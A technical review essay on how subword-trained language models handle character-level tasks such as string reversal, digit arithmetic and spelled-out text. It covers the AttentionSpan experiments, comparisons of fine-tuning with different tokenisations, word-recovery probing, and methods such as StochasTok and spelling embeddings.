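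Spiegel and colleagues accept that a model can spread attention over irrelevant tokens and still work correctly, but hold that a model which doesn't attend to the needed tokens at all can't be carrying out the right algorithm. That is true but hard to apply, because attention weights are never exactly zero, and a low score under rollout doesn't show that the model failed to attend to a token.

### Adding attention to the right tokens

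The best evidence that attention matters in these tasks comes from an intervention in the revised version of the paper. Spiegel and colleagues increased the models' attention to the needed tokens and checked whether the answers improved.

They first ran a model on inputs of the familiar length and summed the attention each head gave to the tokens in the reference mask. They then selected the heads with the highest totals, about the top 10%. Summing over many examples also favours heads that are active only in special cases, such as a particular carry in addition.

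On longer inputs, they added a constant, typically between 0.3 and 2.0, to the selected heads' weights on every needed token. They did this after the weights had been scaled to add up to one, so the total could exceed one. If a head gave the needed letter a weight of 0.05 and the constant was 1, the weight rose to 1.05, and the letter's contribution to that head's output became 21 times as large. The other tokens kept their combined weight of 0.95.

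Accuracy on the longer inputs rose by up to 90 percentage points. Only Llama and Qwen are named in the reported results, so it isn't clear whether the method works as well on Gemma.

#### A conditional version for value assignment

The same change didn't work for value assignment. To translate an A in the string, a model has to find the A, match it with the pair A1 and fetch the 1. Spiegel and colleagues found that the attention pattern for this task was often spread over several heads. Adding weight to all the marked tokens in every selected head would force the whole pattern onto each head, which probably disrupts the way the pattern is divided among them.

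They therefore added the constant only where a head's weight on a needed token was above a threshold. A head that attended weakly to the pair A1 could get a boost there, but it would get none on the A in the string if its weight on that letter was below the threshold. This raised accuracy, though sometimes by less than in the simpler tasks, because needed tokens that started below the threshold got no boost.

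The improvement shows that attention did limit accuracy on the value-assignment task, so the nearly equal average scores for right and wrong answers probably hid differences in a few heads.

#### What the intervention proves

In string reversal, the reference mask marks the letter that the model has to write next. The intervention therefore gives the model the location of the answer, so the accuracy afterwards doesn't measure what the model can do by itself.

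It does show that the selected heads affect the output, and that the rest of the network can use the right letter once it arrives, even in strings longer than those it trained on. Many of the errors therefore came mainly from failing to find the letter. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the difference between 4.55% and 2.36%, because the researchers changed the attention and observed the result.

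It doesn't validate rollout, however, because the researchers chose and changed individual heads using their raw attention, not rollout. It also doesn't show that the model's original correct answers depended on these heads as much, because the researchers added weights of up to 2.0, which is more than the model could produce itself.

The gain is also a best case. According to the appendix, the researchers chose the number of heads that gave the largest improvement on the task, and they also tuned the constant and the threshold. They report no control in which they added the same weight to other tokens, such as a wrong letter. If the model then wrote that letter, it would show that the heads copy whatever they attend to. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen heads would show whether high attention to the needed tokens identifies the heads that the model uses for the task.

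## Can a subword-trained model be fine-tuned to do tasks in single characters?

AttentionSpan's attention maps come from models that were pre-trained on subwords and then fine-tuned on single characters. These models learned most of the tasks well on short inputs, so the switch is possible. It is less clear whether the switch helps, because Spiegel and colleagues report no run in which the same models learned the same tasks with their usual tokens, and the studies that made this comparison disagree.

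### How well the models learned

Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned three small models that could already follow instructions: Llama-3.2 and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. Each prompt contained an instruction and a few solved examples. They trained for one pass through the data, in batches of four examples. They don't state the number of training examples, but the first version of their paper reports that pre-trained models began to succeed after only tens or hundreds.

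They tested the models on new problems of the same length as in training (in-distribution) and on longer ones (out-of-distribution).

| Task | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| String reversal | 1–10 characters | 11–50 characters |
| Addition of two numbers | 1–4 digits each | 5–10 digits each |
| Multiplication | 1–3 digits each | 4–6 digits each |
| Flip-flop | 10 commands | 11–100 commands |
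| Value assignment | 5 pairs, string of 5 | 10–50 pairs, string of 10–20 |

The next table gives the percentage of answers in which every character was right, first in-distribution and then out-of-distribution.

| Task | Llama-3.2 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | 95.83 / 53.83 | 98.95 / 21.77 | 96.87 / 6.04 |
| Addition | 96.87 / 1.61 | 100 / 44.75 | 100 / 2.62 |
| Multiplication | 86.00 / 0 | 56.25 / 0 | 89.58 / 0 |
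| Flip-flop | 100 / 99.20 | 100 / 88.50 | 100 / 90.12 |
| Value assignment | 93.95 / 0.52 | 76.04 / 1.04 | 98.95 / 0 |

Qwen2.5 was the only model to score below 86% on short inputs, which it did on multiplication and value assignment. Multiplication requires the longest answers, because the model has to write out the intermediate products. The answer in the published example has 24 characters, so a model that got 97.6% of characters right would complete only about 56% of such answers without a mistake. The training settings may also have suited Qwen2.5 less well, because they came from a search on reversal and addition, and only Llama appears in the published list.

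Small differences between these scores mean little. Nearly all the in-distribution figures are multiples of 1/96, which suggests a test set of 96 problems. A score of 95% would then be uncertain by about four points either way.

Longer inputs were much harder, except in the flip-flop task, where the answer is a single bit and guessing scores 50%. Many of the wrong answers were partly right. On long multiplications, no model got a whole answer right, but 74% to 80% of the characters were correct. In long reversals, Llama-3.2 got 96.18% of the characters right. If its mistakes were spread evenly over strings of 11 to 50 characters, about 34% of the strings would be fully correct, but 53.83% were. The mistakes must therefore cluster in some of the strings, perhaps the longest.

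Llama-3.2 got 65% of characters right in long value assignments, which is less impressive. Every output character in the published example is a 0 or a 1, so random guessing would get half of them right on average.

#### Not every model had to change

For arithmetic, switching to single characters was a smaller change for some models than for others. Qwen2.5 already splits numbers into single digits, while Llama-3.2 groups digits in threes. Gemma 3 probably uses single digits too, because Baeumel and colleagues list its predecessor, Gemma 2, among the models that do. All three had to adapt to numbers written with the ones digit first.

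Familiar digit tokens probably don't explain the results on longer sums. Qwen2.5 got 44.75% of them right, but Gemma 3 scored 2.62%, about the same as Llama-3.2. Qwen2.5 also had the lowest score on short multiplications, despite its familiar tokens.

Reversal may also involve less of a change than it seems, because the strings are random, and Larni and colleagues found that subword tokenisers already split random strings into short pieces. A model that learns to reverse such strings in single characters may do worse on ordinary words, which it usually receives in longer pieces.

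### Training the same network from scratch

To see what pre-training contributed, Spiegel and colleagues also trained the Llama-3.2 network from random starting values. Their first version gives the results.

| Task | From scratch, in-distribution | From scratch, out-of-distribution | Pre-trained, in-distribution | Pre-trained, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | 5.21% | 0% | 95.83% | 53.83% |
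| Addition | 9.37% | 0% | 96.87% | 1.61% |
| Multiplication | 18% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Flip-flop | 68.75% | 50.2% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Value assignment | 4.17% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Counting on | 100% | 0% | 100% | 65.73% |

The revised version states that the models trained from scratch fitted the in-distribution data, but these scores show they mostly didn't. Its table also appears to list the first version's attention scores in the column for out-of-distribution accuracy, so the figures above are the ones to use.

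Several of the from-scratch scores are close to what guessing would achieve. In value assignment, which has five binary outputs, random answers would be right 3.1% of the time. In reversal, the trained network scored 5.21%, while a model that copied its input would get every one-character string right, which would be a tenth of the test if all lengths were equally common.

Pre-training on subwords therefore seems to help a model learn tasks in single characters, even though the text is split into tokens differently. Pre-training may already have taught the model to copy text, look up earlier tokens and follow a pattern of examples. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because the models trained from scratch received no instructions or solved examples.

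The training was probably also too short for a new network, or used too low a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Baeumel and colleagues' four-layer models learned three-digit addition perfectly from scratch with single-digit tokens, but they trained for 200,000 steps of 256 examples each. Their best learning rate was 20 times the one in AttentionSpan's published settings. The low scores from scratch are therefore not evidence that characters are hard to learn from.

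### Matched comparisons with letters

A fair way to compare characters with subwords is to fine-tune the same model on the same examples in both forms. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this with T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model pre-trained on subwords. T5 has one network that processes the input and another that generates the output, and the researchers could split the input, the output or both into characters. They also fine-tuned ByT5-small, a related model pre-trained on bytes.

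The six tasks range from reversing a string to a word search. In the word search, the model receives a definition such as "color" and a row of letters such as "augustmacaronihsilgneerg", and has to find the matching word, "green", which is written backwards in the row. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers. "New tokens" means that the tokens in the test words did not occur in the fine-tuning data.

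| Task | T5, subwords | T5, characters in input only | T5, characters in input and output | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, familiar tokens | 49.3 | 53.4 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Reversal, new tokens | 0.3 | 17.9 | 97.3 | 99.1 |
| Unit conversion, new tokens | 65.0 | 79.1 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Unscrambling a word, new tokens | 2.9 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| Correcting real misspellings | 44.9 | 55.6 | 25.7 | 31.3 |
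| Correcting a misspelling from context | 36.6 | 45.3 | 31.0 | 33.7 |
| Word search, hardest version | 64.1 | 51.1 | 42.7 | 57.5 |

Characters were clearly better than subwords for reversal and unit conversion, which depend only on the characters, not word meanings. With characters, T5, which was pre-trained on subwords, also did nearly as well as ByT5, which was pre-trained on bytes. This is the best evidence that a subword-trained model can adapt to character-level tasks with little or no disadvantage.

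With subwords, T5 could reverse almost no text containing tokens that weren't in the fine-tuning examples, so it had apparently learned each token's spelling from those examples. Larger models learn much more about spelling in pre-training, so the gap may be smaller for them.

The input and the output need separate tests because their effects depended on the task and on whether the tokens were familiar. When only the output was in characters, T5 reversed 99.2% of strings with familiar tokens but only 5.7% of those with new ones. For reversal with familiar tokens, the form of the output mattered most, as in Baeumel and colleagues' addition experiment. Reversing strings with new tokens required characters in both the input and the output. For unscrambling, the form of the input made nearly all the difference.

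Subwords did better when the model had to combine spelling with meaning and context. In the hardest word search, the hidden words overlap and the definitions have new wording. When Huang and colleagues' model used characters for both input and output, 99.8% of its answers were strings that appeared in the puzzle, but only 42.9% fitted the definition. With subwords, both figures were about 68%.

For correcting spelling, the best of these small models used characters in the input and subwords in the output. The characters showed exactly where a misspelling was, and the subwords made whole words easy to produce.

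### Matched comparisons with digits

Results on arithmetic are less consistent. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned a T5 model with 220 million parameters on 1,000 additions, with the numbers written in several ways. With ordinary numbers (832), the model got nothing right once the numbers had five or more digits. With spaces between the digits (8 3 2), it did much better, though its accuracy still fell to zero at 15 digits.

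Single digits were not enough at that length because the model couldn't identify which digit stood for tens, hundreds and so on. With the place value written after each digit, as in 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to 15 digits. Splitting numbers into digits made addition easier to learn from few examples, but with enough training data every format reached at least 97%.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters on between 8,192 and 524,288 problems, with numbers split into tokens of one, two or three digits. The three versions did about equally well at addition, but the single-digit version still did better at multiplication. It achieved these results even though Pythia was pre-trained with longer number tokens.

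Their experiment still doesn't compare single digits with Pythia's usual tokens. They grouped digits from the right, while Pythia's tokeniser groups them from the left, so all three versions were somewhat unfamiliar to the model. They also didn't search for the best training settings in every condition, and some runs were unstable.

#### Length in digits or in tokens

Zhou and colleagues' tests on numbers longer than the ten-digit maximum in training suggest a disadvantage of single-digit tokens. When a fine-tuned model with single-digit tokens had to add 3 to the eleven-digit number 83186863480, it answered 8318686351, the result of dropping the last digit and then adding 3.

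With three-digit tokens, a fine-tuned model could get 90% of sums right when one number had 11 digits and the other had up to eight. An 11-digit number takes four such tokens, the same as a ten-digit one, so the model had seen inputs of that length. Accuracy fell quickly to zero once a number needed a fifth token. The limit seems to depend more on the number of tokens than the number of digits, and numbers split into single digits reach it sooner.

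This matters for AttentionSpan, where accuracy drops sharply on longer inputs. If the model used longer tokens, some of those failures might not occur on inputs with the same number of characters.

#### Changing the tokeniser during fine-tuning

*Number Cookbook* (2024), a study of how well models handle numbers, gives the most direct warning against switching. In 900-million-parameter models trained from scratch, single-digit tokens beat two- and three-digit tokens on addition and multiplication. At 3 billion parameters, two-digit tokens matched single digits on addition, but three-digit tokens still did worse. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* also found that single-digit tokens consistently beat three-digit ones when models learned several numerical tasks.

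*Number Cookbook* then tested the change on Llama 3.1 8B, which was pre-trained with three-digit tokens. The researchers fine-tuned it on a mixture of tasks with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Short numbers have up to four digits, and medium numbers have five to eight.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Whole numbers, short | Whole numbers, medium | Decimals, short | Decimals, medium |
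|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 95% | 38% | 90% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned with usual tokens | 95% | 65% | 96% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned with single digits | 93% | 59% | 33% | 30% |

When numbers were split into single digits, the model was slightly worse at adding whole numbers than with its usual tokens, and much worse at adding decimals. For multiplying short fractions, its accuracy was 9% with single digits and 43% with the usual tokens.

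*Number Cookbook* reports that no version with a changed tokeniser, number format or position encoding beat ordinary fine-tuning. It also says that none beat the original model, but this is too strong, because the model fine-tuned with single digits scored 59% on whole numbers of medium length, compared with 38% for the original.

The poor results on decimals may come more from the training method than from single digits. LoRA leaves most of the model unchanged, which could make it hard for the model to adapt to new input. The decimal scores are also nearly the same for short and medium numbers, whereas difficulty with the arithmetic itself should affect longer numbers more. Perhaps the model often got the format or the decimal point wrong. Zhou and colleagues, who trained each model on a single operation, found no such loss.

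AttentionSpan's scores are hard to interpret without a comparison, as the whole-number results show. Llama-3.2's 96.87% on short additions is weak evidence that characters suit the task, because the larger Llama 3.1 scored 95% on numbers of the same length with its usual tokens, before any fine-tuning, and giving it single digits didn't improve its score.

### Practice with smaller pieces

If unfamiliar tokens are the problem, some practice with them before fine-tuning should help. *StochasTok* (2025) tested a related idea on a model with 50 million parameters that had trained for 30,000 steps on web text with ordinary subwords. The model trained for another 2,000 steps on the same kind of text, but with some tokens randomly split into smaller ones. A control model had the same extra training with ordinary tokens. Both then learned a set of language games that depend on the letters in words.

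Only the model given extra training on split tokens beforehand learned the games well. The same difference appeared with GPT-2, where extra training on ordinary tokens had no effect. The training on split tokens came to about 7% of the original training, so a model may not need full pre-training on characters. However, the experiment doesn't test single characters specifically, and both models are small by today's standards.

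A model can also learn a letter task without any change to its tokens. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* fine-tuned GPT-4o on whole words and the number of r's in each. On 7,790 test words, the fine-tuned model miscounted r in 0.74%, m in 1.60% and a in 12.61%. The low error rate for m suggests that the model learned more than the answers for r, but the higher rate for a shows that the skill didn't carry over equally to every letter.

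Large models may need less training on single characters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models cope surprisingly well with text split in unfamiliar ways, even without further training. Some of the accuracy in AttentionSpan may therefore reflect an ability the models had before fine-tuning, but Spiegel and colleagues' tables don't include scores from before fine-tuning.

### The missing experiment

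To find out whether characters make these tasks easier, researchers would need to fine-tune a model such as Llama-3.2 on AttentionSpan's problems with each of the four combinations of usual tokens or single characters in the input and output. The vocabulary already includes single characters, so all four versions could start from the same model. Baeumel and colleagues used this design for small models trained from scratch and leave direct evidence from large models to future work.

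A fifth version should split the text into random pieces of several characters, which would be about as unfamiliar as single characters but would still hide letters inside tokens. If the model did well with single characters and badly with random pieces, visible letters would be the likely reason. If it did equally badly with both, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation. Repeating the experiment after a short period of further training, as in *StochasTok*, would show how much of the disadvantage from unfamiliarity is temporary.

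Several details could decide the result:

- **Amount of data.** Each version should see the same problems, with tests after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and more examples. Nogueira and colleagues found large differences between formats with 1,000 examples that almost disappeared with more data.
- **Computation.** Character sequences are longer, so the same problems take more computation. A second set of runs should give each version the same amount.
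- **Training settings.** The researchers should choose the learning rate separately for each version, use problems outside the final test to do so, and repeat each run with several random starts.
- **Scoring.** The score should be the share of complete answers that are correct as text. Accuracy per token isn't comparable when tokens differ in length.
- **Length.** Results should be broken down by the number of characters and the number of tokens, to show which of the two limits the model.
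- **Test size.** With 2,000 problems per condition instead of 96, a score of 95% would be uncertain by only about one point.

The reversal task should include English words as well as random strings, because the usual tokens contain more letters each in words than in random strings. The arithmetic tasks should include Qwen2.5 as a check. Its tokeniser already splits numbers into single digits, so its usual tokens and the character version should give almost the same results. If they didn't, something other than digit splitting would be affecting the comparison.

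## How do subword-trained models read spelled-out text without further training?

A subword vocabulary includes single characters, so researchers can bypass the tokeniser and give a model text letter by letter without retraining it. Instruction-tuned models often understand such text because they reassemble the words internally. Some of the attention goes into this reassembly, which makes attention maps harder to interpret.

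### Other splits of the same string

A tokenisation is non-canonical if its tokens spell the right string but differ from the split the tokeniser normally makes. The toy tokeniser trained on "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest" always splits "lowest" into low and est. Its vocabulary also allows "low" to be split into lo and w, or into l, o and w, and "est" into es and t, or into e, s and t. That makes nine possible splits of "lowest", eight of them non-canonical. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and ordinary training uses only the canonical one.

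In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks covering school science, common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. They gave the models non-canonical input, either splitting each usual token at random into smaller valid tokens or splitting the whole text into characters. The table shows the average share of its usual score that each model kept.

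| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages overstate weak results, because even a model that guesses keeps part of its score. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options, OLMo fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when its input was split into characters. It kept 43% of its original score, but only 19% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

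All three models kept more of their score when they wrote a free answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because models write in their usual tokens, so a longer answer soon gives them familiar text to continue from.

### Tasks where another split helped

On four tasks chosen because the usual tokens seemed unsuitable, Llama 3.1 8B did better with a different split of the input.

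| Task | New split | Usual tokens | New split's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the most common letter in a word | Characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| List words whose initials spell a given string | Characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a program | Characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Threes from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The arithmetic result is cleaner evidence about token boundaries than Singh and Strouse's experiment with commas. Llama normally splits 8492079913 into 849|207|991|3, and the new split is 8|492|079|913. Both splits have four tokens, so the gain can't come from a longer input.

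The results for letters are less consistent. Xu and Ma found no benefit from forcing single characters in their counting test. All three models did worse with characters on CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks, which tests spelling and the editing of letters and words. Llama's score fell from 68.0% to 52.7%. The gain on program descriptions is also hard to explain, because the task depends on what the code does more than on how it is spelled.

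### Why base models write gibberish

Base models, which have had only pre-training, respond very differently to spelled-out text. When Zheng and colleagues gave such models instructions split into single characters, the answers contained phrases like "I aam glade tio hear". At best, 32% of the words in the answers were among the 10,000 most common in English.

Most of the improvement came in the first stage of instruction tuning, when a model learns from example instructions and responses. To find out what mattered in this stage, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways and again gave it spelled-out instructions.

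| Fine-tuning | Common English words in the answers |
|---|---|
| Normal procedure | 79% |
| No markers between instruction and response | 7% |
| Markers kept, but both parts taken from one continuous response | 18% |

The model therefore needed both real instructions and a clear sign of where the response begins. A plain question-and-answer format was enough to mark where it begins.

Base models can still read spelled-out words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B repeated 90.8% of them correctly, and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. The models also had to choose which of two words was misspelled, when one contained a misspelling and the other was only split into characters. The base version scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Both versions seem to treat an unusual split as bad spelling. A base model continues text in the style it has seen, so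 it produces more bad spelling than an instruction-tuned model, which has learned to answer in normal English.

### Other languages and fine-tuned models

The ability is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three models in 27 languages. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 24% of its score when text was split at random and 41% when it was split into characters. Qwen3-8B lost 11% and 16%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 10% and 21%.

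Much of the performance loss comes from the changed token boundaries rather than the longer input. When Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with a token count within 5% of the usual number, most of the loss remained.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more dependent on its usual tokens. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of letter games using its usual tokens, and it scored 94.0%. Splitting the text into tokens at random lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points. This drop almost disappeared when the fine-tuning examples were split in many different ways.

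Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Steger and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved letter games as examples. When the examples were in the usual tokens, the model scored 83.9% on questions in the usual tokens and 70.3% on randomly split questions. When they split the examples at random too, its score on the randomly split questions rose to 81.7%. AttentionSpan's prompts also include solved examples in single characters, which may make the format easier to follow.

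### Finding the original words inside the model

A model could answer a spelled-out question by working with letters throughout, or by first rebuilding the words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang and colleagues looked for rebuilt words in three instruction-tuned models.

They applied the logit lens to every character position in every layer. At each position they kept the five most probable tokens. A layer's recovery score is the share of the question's usual tokens that appear anywhere in these lists:

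R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

T is the set of usual tokens in the question, and P is the set of tokens in the lists. If T has ten tokens and eight of them are also in P, the score is 80%.

The table gives results for ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The recovery score is the highest that any layer reached.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, usual tokens | Change with characters | Recovery score |
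|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| ARC-Easy | Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 75.0% |
| ARC-Easy | Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 72.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | −5.9 points | 96.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3% | −9.1 points | 59.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.9% | −33.4 points | 57.7% |

In Gemma, most words appeared in the early layers and remained readable. In Qwen and Llama, about a quarter appeared early, and most of the rest appeared only in the middle and late layers.

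The late rise may partly come from the method, because the logit lens normally shows a model's prediction of the next token. After "natural", a model might predict "gas" before it has processed the g. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis and counted a word only if it appeared at the positions of its own characters. The scores were slightly lower, but the pattern across layers was the same.

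A high recovery score doesn't guarantee good answers either. Qwen and Llama had similar scores, yet Llama lost far more accuracy. Within a model family, models with stronger recovery in the early layers lost less accuracy. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion.

#### Removing the word

To test whether the models use the rebuilt words, Yang and colleagues removed them. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector w, which the model compares with its final vector to score that token. At the positions of a word's characters, the researchers changed each vector h to

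h − (h · w) w

If w has length one, this removes exactly the part of h that points in the word's direction. They made the change in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last.

Accuracy fell substantially in all three models and on all four benchmarks when the removal began in the early layers, but hardly changed when it began later. In Qwen and Llama, most of the drop came from removing the quarter of the words that had appeared early, and removing words that appeared later had little effect. The models therefore seem to use a rebuilt word soon after it forms. Removing the direction of an unrelated word from the same positions would be a useful further control.

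#### Keeping the letters apart

The researchers then stopped the characters of each word from attending to one another, leaving all other attention unchanged. Blocking this attention from an early layer onwards lowered accuracy substantially, while blocking it only in later layers had much less effect. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered recovery scores for every model and benchmark.

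In one example, a model was asked for the capital of France in a prompt split into single characters, with attention blocked only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, while "Rome" rose to 17%, "Berlin" to 12% and "Madrid" to 7%. The model still favoured capital cities but could no longer identify the country. Later positions could still attend to every letter of "France", so access to the separate letters was not enough to identify it.

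### How the pieces come together

Models also rebuild words from larger pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token into two to five pieces. In the middle layers, the vector at the last piece was closer to the original word's embedding than to any other in more than 80% of cases. They compared the vectors with input embeddings, which avoids the logit lens's bias towards the next token.

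In words that normally take two tokens, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and then this attention fell by up to about 90%. Most of the attention that rebuilds these words therefore occurs near the start of the network.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the roles of attention and the feed-forward network. Llama 2 can rebuild "poor" from "po" + "or", but it does badly with "error" from "err" + "or". Both splits end in the same token, so any difference at that token must come from the piece before it. They copied the output of one early attention layer at "or" from successful splits like "po" + "or" into failed ones. On average, this moved the final representation 53% of the way towards the successful word.

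They also compared splits with the same first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward output from the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings in information from the earlier token, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. The same two stages occurred in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested.

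Models need more layers to read longer words, and the middle pieces of these words pass information along. In five-piece words, disrupting the three middle positions reduced the match with the original word by up to 21%. A letter at the start of a word can therefore matter even if the last letter hardly attends to it directly.

Subword-trained models can't always rebuild a word from its pieces. Llama 2 can rebuild "advanced" from the tokens "ad" and "vanced", but not from "advance" and "d". In the second case, it seems to treat the "d" as the start of a new word and predicts continuations such as "raft" (as in "draft").

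### Maps of words and maps of symbols

A character-level attention map of ordinary language therefore mixes attention that rebuilds words with attention that relates words to each other. Suppose a subword tokeniser splits "What is the capital of France?" into seven tokens, one for each word with any preceding space and one for the question mark. The attention map then has 28 filled cells. Splitting the question into single characters gives 30 tokens and 465 filled cells. Of these cells, 67 connect a character to an earlier one in the same subword token, and they have no counterpart in the subword map.

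The other cells are also easy to misread, because a later position that attends to the final e of "France" is probably retrieving information about the country rather than the letter. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that the last position of a multi-token word loses information about individual tokens in the early layers. For questions about meaning, a subword map may be easier to read, even though it shows no letters.

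String reversal and digit addition work on individual characters. The string "dh13" doesn't spell a word, and the model has to output each character separately. Some evidence suggests that models do much less rebuilding of words from pieces in such cases. Busigin and Pinter repeated their attention test on ordinary pairs of words such as "the cat" and "a cat", which don't need to be joined into one word. Copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Kaplan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish real words from shuffled pieces with 89% accuracy in the middle layers, so the model represents the two differently.

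The contrast is not absolute, because random strings can contain words by accident. AttentionSpan's value assignment example, ABBEDACABCD, includes BED and CAB. Models may also differ in how they read digits. Qwen2.5 normally receives single digits, so it has no multi-digit tokens to rebuild, but Llama-3.2 has a token for 124 and might assemble it from 1, 2 and 4. That would be unhelpful in AttentionSpan's additions, which start with the ones digit.

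A model can also combine letters without losing them. The byte-level model that Wang and colleagues studied gathers information near the ends of words, yet after fine-tuning it swapped letters in English words correctly 99.6% of the time. A comparable subword model was correct 9.6% of the time on words and 73.1% on random strings.

Yang and colleagues tested word recovery on question answering, in models without task-specific fine-tuning. Their findings may not hold for AttentionSpan's fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can change how a model handles different token splits. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune a model to reverse both English words and random strings, then block attention between neighbouring characters in the first five layers. If accuracy fell only for English words, the model would be rebuilding them before reversing them. If it fell for neither, researchers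 could read the map letter by letter with more confidence.

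## Can a model keep the efficiency of subwords and still see characters?

A model can do both to a large extent, although the available methods help with some character tasks much more than others. One approach keeps subword tokens and adds information about their letters, as Cosma and colleagues' small character module does. The other takes bytes as input and groups them inside the network, so that the layers that need the most computation process a shorter sequence. Grouping doesn't make attention maps easier to read, because it only moves the boundaries between pieces of text into the model.

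### Random splits during training

*StochasTok* changes only how the training text is split. It first tokenises the text as usual. It then picks a token at random, replaces it with two smaller tokens from the vocabulary that together spell the same string, and repeats this a set number of times.

With the toy vocabulary learned from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", the word "lowest" starts as the tokens "low" and "est". If the method picks "low", it can only split it into "lo" and "w", because "ow" is not in the vocabulary. A later step may split "lo" into "l" and "o". Each step adds at most one token, and by default the number of steps is a tenth of the number of tokens, so the tokenised text grows by at most 10%. After training, the model can go back to ordinary tokens with no added overhead.

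The researchers also tried using random splits from the start of pre-training, rather than only in the short extra training described earlier. They then used ordinary tokens to fine-tune the 50-million-parameter model on the same letter games, such as finding which of four words contains the most n's. It soon answered almost perfectly, while a model pre-trained on ordinary tokens never reached high accuracy. The two models did about equally well on general language benchmarks.

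For addition, the researchers trained models on four kinds of tokenisation and tested each model on all four. The model trained on single characters quickly became almost perfect on questions split into single characters, but scored near zero on the other three kinds. The model trained with random splits was almost perfect on all four, probably because it had seen the same number split in many ways during training and so didn't depend on one of them. The largest model they pre-trained with random splits had 275 million parameters, so it isn't clear how much a large model would gain.

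### Spelling in the embeddings

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* puts a token's spelling directly into its vector. The method looks up a vector for each of the token's first 16 bytes, rotates each one by an amount that depends on the byte's place in the token, and adds them up. It then averages the result with the token's ordinary vector:

e(t) = ½ [u(t) + (1/α) Σᵢ Rᵢ v(bᵢ)], where i runs from 1 to 16

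Here u(t) is the ordinary vector of token t, bᵢ is its i-th byte, v(bᵢ) is that byte's vector and Rᵢ is the rotation for position i. The constant α keeps the two parts similar in size. Without the rotation, the byte vectors of "rat" and "tar" would have the same sum. The method adds only 256 vectors to the model and leaves the sequence length unchanged.

The table shows the accuracy of two models with about 800 million parameters, each given three solved examples.

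| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 0% | 0% |

Both models tended to write the word forwards when asked to reverse it. The paper concludes that reversing a word requires an algorithm as well as knowledge of its letters. Output may be another obstacle, because the new vectors describe only the tokens the model reads, and the model must still choose subwords that spell the answer. Huang and colleagues' T5 model could reverse unfamiliar tokens reliably only when both input and output were in characters. Fine-tuning might also have helped, since neither model had been trained on the task.

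The spelling vectors improved general language modelling about as much as 8% more computation would have. The test loss fell from 2.912 to 2.897 with the full method and to 2.899 without the rotations, so the gain hardly depended on letter order.

### Practice with character positions

A model can also learn spelling from exercises based on its own vocabulary. *Enhancing Character-Level Understanding in LLMs through Token Internal Structure Learning* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains models to list each token's characters and their positions in reverse order. For "girl", the answer is 4: l, 3: r, 2: i, 1: g. Because the positions count down, the model has to start with the token's length. A second version adds the same exercise for whole sentences.

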